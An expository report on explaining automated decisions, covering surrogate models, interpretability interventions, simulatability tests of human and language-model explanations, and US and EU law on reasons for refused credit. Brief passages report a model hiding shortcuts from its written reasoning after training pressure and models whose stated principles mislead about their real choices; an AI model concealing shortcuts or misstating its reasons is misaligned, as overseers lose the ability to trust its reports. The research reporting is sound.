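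Suppose a network makes the toy lender's decisions, and one of its neurons has activity 1 for applicants with low debt and 0 for everyone else. The lender approves three of the eight applicants, so the odds of approval start at 3/5. Two of the approved applicants and two of the refused ones have low debt, so the odds after the update are (2*e* + 1)/(2*e* + 3), or about 0.76. The neuron's strength is ½ · log(0.76/0.6), or about 0.12. A neuron that responds to steady income in the same way has a strength of 0.35.

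This strength measures how closely a neuron's activity is associated with a proposition, not how the neuron affects the network's output. For only applicant A and the three nearest neighbours, a neuron that responds to guarantors has a strength of 0.31 for approval, because the one applicant with a guarantor is approved. It would have the same strength even if the rest of the network did not use its output. The linear surrogate for the same four cases, by contrast, gave the guarantor a weight of 0.

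Interventions are therefore essential here too. Hornischer and Leitgeb trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit and pushed their activity far in the opposite direction. The network always changed its answer, except when the digit was 1. However, a change to any other digit counted as a success, and a large enough disturbance might cause errors on its own. In a harder test, they tried to make the network report a particular digit that wasn't in the image by changing the 20 neurons that counted most strongly for that digit. This worked about 60 percent of the time for seven of the ten digits and less often for 3, 4 and 9.

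Another test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Changing ten neurons in the last layer turned correct "positive" answers into "negative" in 97.9 percent of cases, and a similar change turned "negative" into "positive" in 98.6 percent. Success in both directions suggests that the method found neurons with the right kind of influence, but it doesn't show which words or phrases in a review the model relied on.

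### Whether a named feature is a reason

The "6 plus 9" feature does well on the five conditions for reading part of a surrogate as a reason. Anyone who can add understands its content. It makes answers ending in 5 more likely, and the graph shows how strong it is relative to other features. Interventions support claims about what would have happened without it, and it also responds to other sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9. It is therefore a good candidate for an explanatory reason why Claude answered 95.

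Most features are less clear. Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabelled even a "6 plus 9" feature as "sum ends in 5", because they judged it by the texts in which it was active. They also examined twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, so there was no general "say 'during'" feature. One of the features they grouped under "Michael Jordan" responds more strongly to "synergy". The researchers therefore group features with similar roles by hand. The meaning that readers can interpret is then the group's, and the group is partly the researchers' own construction.

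A graph of active features can also omit reasons that depend on something being absent. When Claude recognises a name, other features suppress its "can't answer" features. To explain a confident but invented answer, a researcher has to know why those features were inactive, but the graph doesn't normally show inactive features. Similarly, a refused loan applicant might need to know that the lack of a guarantor mattered.

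Successful interventions show that a feature is a cause. For Baum and colleagues, a cause can also be a motivating reason if it carries information that helped determine the output. Evidence from inside the network is more relevant to their account than a surrogate's fidelity. Graff's objection still applies, because showing that a feature makes an answer more likely doesn't show that the network takes anything to count in favour of that answer. Hornischer and Leitgeb's formula doesn't show this either, since it assigns a strength to any neuron whose activity varies with the proposition.

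Access to the network's internal features does help answer the question about applicant B's guarantor. Suppose the lender's network has a guarantor feature that feeds a "has some security" feature. A builder could switch off the guarantor feature while processing B's application and measure the security feature's activity. If that activity fell, the guarantor had contributed to the assessment, even if the network still approved B.

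## Testing attributed reasons by the predictions they support

Applicant A can't switch off a guarantor feature without access to the lender's network. A has only the clerk's reason, but can test it by using it to predict other decisions. These predictions test Zerilli's condition that an ascribed reason must track the system's behaviour. Researchers call a system simulatable if a person can predict its outputs for new inputs. An explanation passes the test if people who have it predict the outputs better than people who don't.

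Suppose a new clerk knows only that the lender approved A and has to predict its decisions for A's three nearest neighbours. If the clerk assumes small changes make no difference, he or she predicts three approvals and gets one right. With the rule "approve if income is steady and debt is low", the clerk gets all three right, and with "approve whenever income is steady", two.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

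normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The two-condition rule scores 1, and the one-condition rule scores (2/3 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 1/2. A negative score means the explanation made the clerk's predictions worse.

### Written explanations as surrogates

A reader can use an explanation in ordinary language to make predictions, even though it has no weights to add up. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a language model's explanation that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". That would be a poor policy, but if the explanation is accurate, an auditor can work out which harmless requests the model will refuse and which harmful ones it will answer. The explanation and its reader together take an input and return a prediction, as a surrogate does. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* draws the same parallel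 with LIME, and *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes explaining as an attempt to pass on a mental model that the receiver can use to make predictions.

An explanation's fidelity depends on both the text and the reader, because the reader has to derive predictions from the text. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) imagine a model that explains an answer with "omnivores can use chopsticks". A reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect the model to answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks. Without that knowledge, the reader couldn't predict the answer from the explanation, because it doesn't mention pigs. The prediction could also fail because the model lacks the information that pigs are omnivores, even if it applies its stated principle consistently.

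Several of these papers call the gain in prediction "faithfulness". In this report's terms, it measures fidelity, because it compares predicted outputs with actual outputs. It is evidence about the system's reasons only to the extent that attributing the wrong reasons would have led to wrong predictions.

### People predicting with LIME and Anchors

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first experiments that isolated what explanations add to people's predictions of a model's outputs. They tested 32 trained undergraduates, some twice, and collected 2,166 responses. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000.

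In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the target's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again for the same new inputs. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the target's output for it and an altered version of the input. They predicted the target's output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

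Two precautions make the results more trustworthy. The explanations never concerned the inputs on which participants had to predict the target's answers, so they couldn't give those answers away. The target was also wrong on half of the inputs, so participants couldn't succeed by working out the correct answer themselves.

Besides LIME and Anchors, Hase and Bansal tested a "decision boundary" method, which shows step by step how to change an input until the output flips, and a "prototype" method, which shows the most similar known case. They also tested a composite of all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both targets.

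| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant, LIME's for income and the prototype method's in the counterfactual test. Chance alone would produce about one such result. The prototype method is also a classifier that explains its own decisions, so its success is weak evidence about surrogates. But the margins of error were around 10 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

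A correct anchor may not help when the input changes. In one failure, the target rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review began "A teary film", so the anchor no longer applied and gave participants no basis for a prediction.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed "why the system thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. The composite was among the best-rated explanations but didn't clearly improve predictions. Asking applicants whether they find an explanation satisfactory is therefore a poor substitute for testing it.

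### Language models explaining their own answers

Chen and colleagues applied this kind of test to language models' written explanations. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, readers will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. On yes/no questions, readers' inferences from GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations matched the models' answers about 80 percent of the time. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well it predicted the model's answers. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well readers could predict the answers without the explanations, so the 80 percent figure doesn't show that the explanations helped.

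*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds that comparison and uses much newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each of 18 models answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other language models then predicted that model's answers about real cases that differed from the original in at most two facts. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11 to 37 percent. By topic, the normalized gain ranged from 6 percent for moral dilemmas to 43 percent for diabetes. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which also tested human readers, found positive results too.

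Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although the stated principle predicted that it would continue. The swap showed that gender had made a difference, which a test that never varied the pedestrians' gender would not have revealed.

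To test whether these explanations contain information available only to the model itself, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. For the Claude 4.5 models, the normalized gain fell only from 30.2 to 28.0 percent, and the largest drop for any family was 4.3 points. The models' own explanations were consistently better, but those from another family provided about nine tenths of the benefit.

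In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage in a different test. They trained two small models on identical evidence about how one of them behaves, and the other predicted that behaviour as well as the first did. That test used yes/no predictions rather than written explanations, so the two results don't directly conflict.

Karvonen and colleagues also looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations instead of using prepared questions. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a script with a function called randomNum(max, min) and described randomNum(10, 2) as returning values from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. An investigating model generated the hypothesis that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, but in 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the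 parameters "a" and "b".

Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to build a test of tools that read a network's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. A strong language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and predicted whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. None of the three tools improved its predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but one tool's outputs stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 percent of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. This is evidence against treating a list of active features as a list of reasons. It doesn't count against the interventions on internal features described earlier, because the predictor could read the network's activity but not change it.

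### Self-reports checked against known weights

Hoffman could not tell whether Judge 15 had poor insight or the fitted formula had the wrong weights, because nobody knew the true ones. Comparing two explanations always has this weakness. If they disagree, either may be wrong, and if they agree, both may be. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided the problem by choosing the weights themselves:

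1. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as natural light and ceiling height.
2. They gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100. The character picks the option with the higher weighted sum. If Macbeth's weights were 40 for light and −60 for ceiling height, a condo that scored 0.5 and 0.2 on these would get 20 − 12 = 8. It would beat a brighter one with high ceilings that scored 0.9 and 0.8 and got 36 − 48 = −12.
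3. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing them the weights.
4. They had the models make new choices and fitted a logistic regression to these, which is a surrogate for the model's choices. Its weights correlated with the chosen ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.
5. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute.

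The reported weights correlated with the fitted ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters not included in that training. The training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

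Because the weights are random, a model that describes what most buyers want would do badly. Macbeth is as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Before the models were trained on choices, their reports correlated with the fitted weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models also couldn't have inferred their weights by looking back at their choices, because they never chose and reported in the same conversation.

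*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses a similar design and scores how well a model's choices follow the intended weights separately from how well its reports match its choices. Suppose a model learns to give low debt a weight of 20 when the researchers intended 50. If it reports 20, its report is accurate even though it didn't learn the intended weight.

Even this design doesn't show how the model reaches its reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model retrieves without monitoring its own decision. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility. A stored description can still be accurate, but it might become outdated if later training changed the choices but not the description. Knowing the weights also doesn't prove that the model multiplies and adds, since Hoffman's point about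 *X* + *Y* applies here.

When nobody has trained a model to weigh attributes in a known way, an intervention can help to decide whether a surrogate or the model's self-report better identifies its reasons. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), a surrogate fitted to GPT-5-mini's choices between hospitals predicted 84.7 percent of its further choices. The attribute that GPT-5-mini named as decisive was also decisive in the surrogate in 64.4 percent of cases. The mismatches alone don't show which account was wrong, so the researchers removed or equalized the evidence for one attribute at a time in a set of choices about drugs. Where the two accounts disagreed, the surrogate more often identified the attribute with the greater effect.

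### When the reader already knows the answer

The new clerk might already believe that any sensible lender wants a steady income and low debt. The clerk would then predict all three of A's neighbours correctly without an explanation, so even an accurate explanation could not improve those predictions.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in tests that use language models as readers. The readers had to predict the outputs of text classifiers, and half of those outputs were wrong, so a reader that always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. Some readers scored above 0.7 on several data sets after seeing only the task and the names of the classes, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations, including LIME's, improved scores only a little. For a classifier that sorted biographies by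 profession, readers scored the same with a method that associated "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S." as with one that listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it.

Hiding the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", doesn't solve the problem. Poché and colleagues invented a worthless explanation that only names the predicted class. It beat every real concept-based method, because readers could learn from it that Class 0 meant "surgeon" and work out the rest themselves. They recommend including such an explanation in every test as a check, and using more cases in which the target is wrong.

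*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests explanations without a reader. It uses a fixed rule to turn an existing explanation into a predictor, without further training. This isolates what the explanation contains, but a person might not be able to use it as well as the fixed rule does.

Another response is to define an explanation relative to its reader. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) uses a framework in which someone needs an explanation when their model of the system and their beliefs about the situation don't account for what they observed, and an explanation adds what is missing. On this view, "low debt was decisive" may explain the decision to A but not to an experienced clerk who already knew that. Karvonen and colleagues' results also suggest that the reader matters. Explanations from models they had trained to explain themselves helped weak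 readers but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Right predictions from the wrong reasons

For applicant B, the rule "approve whenever income is steady" would get a perfect score on the test, although it omits low debt and the guarantor. A clerk who expects every neighbour to get B's decision is right about two of the three without the rule and all three with it, so the normalized gain is 1. If the test also includes applicants who differ from B in two facts, the clerk's accuracy is 2/6 without the rule and 5/6 with it, so the gain falls to 3/4.

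A high score is also less informative if someone has trained the explanations to achieve it. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains a model's written reasoning to help a reader predict its answers. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method gained 35 percentage points on questions with a planted hint but only 2 on more general ones. Training can also make the written reasons less complete. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, and that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them then rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

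## Reasons owed to the person decided about

A refused applicant usually gets a single statement of reasons, whereas a clerk who finds that an explanation predicts badly can ask for another. The law in the United States and the European Union sets minimum standards for this statement. It has to be both accurate and readable, so a lender that relies on a surrogate can't sacrifice one for the other.

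### The American rule on refused credit

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must give refused applicants a statement of specific reasons or tell them how to get one. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to indicate the principal reasons. A lender may not simply reply that the applicant failed its internal standards or fell short of a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, interprets the rule in its official *Comment for 1002.9* to mean that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a principal reason, though the CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help. If the age of the applicant's car was a real reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying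 a loan. These are explanatory reasons, and the rule doesn't require them to be good reasons for the decision.

The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice may list "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Leaving out the direction is harmless when it is obvious. But the applicant in an earlier example, who asked for slightly too little, couldn't tell from "amount requested" whether to ask for more or less.

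A surrogate can predict a system's decisions accurately and still give reasons that don't comply. If it wrongly cites race, as in Rudin's example, a notice based on it would be false. A lender can avoid the worst errors by building the surrogate only from facts that its decision system receives. But the system may ignore a fact it receives, so the lender also has to change that fact and see whether the system's output changes.

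Some lenders decide in two stages, and the reasons they give for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. Suppose software scores each application and a loan officer reviews those that pass. If the officer refuses someone because of their debt, the notice must give the officer's reasons, even if the software also scored the debt. A surrogate fitted to the final decisions can't show which stage produced the refusal, so the lender needs a record of the process.

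### Guidance on approximate explanations

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB applied the rule to complex algorithms and concluded that lenders may not use one if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote on methods like LIME and KernelSHAP, it added that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of such explanations because they only approximate a model, and that this "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

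The CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final. A trade article, Liput's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026), describes a "Circular 2026-03" with much the same message, but no CFPB publication confirms it, and the number may be a mistake for 2022-03.

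The circular only interpreted existing law, so its withdrawal has a limited effect. The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and the commentary still requires accurate ones. But lenders no longer have an explicit warning that they must validate approximations.

Explanation tools can be validated to some extent. FinRegLab, an American non-profit research organisation, and Stanford researchers tested open-source tools and tools from seven companies on credit card lending models. Some tools reliably identified features connected with refusals, but they found no tool or technique that suited every purpose. A lender therefore has to test a tool on its own model.

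### An applicant with two ways to get approved

Consider the toy lender's applicant who has a steady income but high debt and no guarantor, and call this applicant D. The lender refuses D, but either of two changes would have been enough for approval:

- D lowers the debt and keeps the steady income.
- D finds a guarantor and keeps the steady income.

A ranked list of reasons would read "1. High debt. 2. No guarantor." Both facts contributed to the refusal, so the list appears to meet the American rule. But D can't tell from the list that one change is enough. A stricter lender that required all three facts could send D the same list, and D would then need both changes.

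The list also omits the steady income, because it counted in D's favour. If D left a steady job for better-paid but irregular work and used the extra money to pay off the debt, the lender would refuse the next application too.

The linear surrogate centred on D gave low debt and a guarantor a weight of 1 each and steady income a weight of 0, so it has the same gap. KernelSHAP does give weight to steady income, with a Shapley value of 0.208, and assigns −0.292 each to the high debt and the missing guarantor. Neither method shows that D needs only one of the two changes. Both also give debt and guarantor equal weight, so the order in which they are listed is arbitrary. D would learn more from being told, "Low debt or a guarantor would have been enough, as long as your income stayed steady."

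Lenders that use a scoring system can choose how to rank the reasons. The CFPB's commentary accepts a comparison with the average applicant who just passed, or with the average of all applicants. It also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results. Suppose the lender uses one of the scorecards described earlier, with 10 points for steady income, 5 for low debt, 1 for a guarantor and a pass mark of 11. If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the comparisons are:

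| | Steady income | Low debt | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's points | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all applicants | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of applicants who scored exactly 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

D falls furthest short on debt when compared with all applicants, but falls short only on the guarantor when compared with those who just passed. The second comparison leaves debt off the list of reasons, even though lowering it would have reversed the decision. The commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason but doesn't define "principal".

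This scorecard is completely readable, but the reasons D receives still depend on which comparison group the lender chooses, much as a surrogate's explanation depends on the neighbourhood its builder chooses. Replacing an opaque system with a readable one, as Rudin proposes, would therefore not remove the lender's choice.

### The procedure "actually applied"

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A woman identified as CK wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator turned her down because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal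 weighting", and the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was factually wrong. Nothing in the judgment suggests that Dun & Bradstreet used a surrogate, but its explanation failed the most basic test for a surrogate, because it pointed to the wrong output for the case it was meant to explain. Comparing the explanation with the decision would have exposed the problem.

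The Court of Justice held that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A company can't avoid this duty by pleading that its system is complex, or fulfil it by handing over a formula or describing every step. The right exists mainly to let people contest decisions. The Court suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result.

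D's two changes are information of this kind. A surrogate could help the lender find them, but the lender should confirm each one by querying the target, because changes that flip a surrogate's decision, like those LORE suggested, often don't flip the target's.

The words "actually applied" are a bigger obstacle for a surrogate. Its weights summarise the target's outputs over a neighbourhood, so they provide evidence about the procedure but do not describe it. A lender that told D about the two changes and the data it used could reasonably claim to comply, while one that sent only a surrogate's weights would have a weaker claim. The Court did not rule on surrogates and left the national court to judge what would be sufficient for CK.

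An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With that list, CK could have tested an explanation on other cases, as a builder tests a surrogate's fidelity. If a company thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, the Court requires the company to submit it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. So a judge may have to check the explanation on the applicant's behalf.

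### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right that CK relied on covers decisions based solely on automated processing. But often a person decides after seeing a system's recommendation, as Herbert does in the hiring example. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions that significantly affect someone and are based on the output of certain high-risk systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

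Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the article's current wording, which entitles the affected person to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

A good surrogate could supply some of the main elements, such as D's high debt and missing guarantor, but it can't explain the system's role in the decision. Staff at one lender may approve whatever the system recommends, while staff at another lender using the same system overrule it in half of all cases. A surrogate fitted to the system's recommendations would be the same for both lenders.

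Article 86's start date is disputable. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as its general start date, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed some provisions. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that the amendment did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 86 belongs to a separate section on remedies, which suggests that it already applies. But it depends on the high-risk category, and most of the rules for that category don't apply yet. Unless a court or regulator settles the matter sooner, D can't safely rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

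### Different purposes, different neighbours

The CFPB's withdrawn circular described several purposes of the American notice, including discouraging discrimination, helping people improve their credit, and letting them correct mistakes. Each purpose calls for a different comparison.

To contest the refusal, D may need to compare two versions of the same record. Suppose D's debt looks high only because a credit bureau still lists a loan that D has repaid. The relevant neighbour is identical to D except for that entry, and querying the system once about this neighbour would show whether the error changed the decision. But applicants first have to find the error. Crosman reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) that from 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct it. This will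 help customers find wrong entries but won't tell them which entries affected the decision.

If the record is correct and D wants to get approved next time, the neighbours should be situations that D can reach. The builder should vary the debt and the guarantor but not D's age or a bankruptcy ten years ago. Some changes also cause others. For example, paying off a debt may use up savings that the lender counts. The answer can also go out of date, because the lender may retrain its system before D applies again.

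An auditor checking for discrimination has to look beyond the cases close to D's. To detect direct use of sex, the auditor has to change only the recorded sex of many different applicants and see whether the decisions change. Detecting proxies such as postcodes requires comparing outcomes for the men and women who actually apply.

The law affects which of these tests a lender has reason to run. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that a rule in effect since 21 July 2026 removes the "effects test", or disparate impact, from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice that was neutral on its face could be unlawful because of its effects on a protected group. A lender concerned only with the amended regulation now has less reason to compare outcomes between groups, though a proxy harms applicants as much as before.

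### Whether accuracy matters more

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that accuracy can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing its mechanism, because they had good evidence that it worked. The same argument applies to lending. If an opaque system wrongly refuses 40 of every 1,000 reliable borrowers and a readable one wrongly refuses 50, the ten extra people refused by the readable system would presumably prefer a loan to a clear explanation of the refusal.

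However, an accurate system can still be wrong about D if D's record contains an error, and D may be the only person who can notice it. Accuracy also doesn't rule out discrimination, since a protected characteristic may help to predict repayment. Wrong refusals are also hard to count, because a lender sees whether approved borrowers repay but never whether D would have repaid. Its evidence of accuracy is therefore weakest for the people who ask for reasons.

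London's argument is more persuasive against bad explanations. An applicant who is given the wrong reasons may spend months fixing something that did not affect the decision, and would have been better off being told that the reasons were unknown.

A lender can add a surrogate without losing accuracy, because the target still makes the same decisions. The lender has to choose between accuracy and explanation when it can't confirm that the surrogate's reasons are the target's. The 2022 circular would have prohibited the lender from using the system in that case. Even without the circular, the lender must send D a notice that accurately describes the factors its system used.
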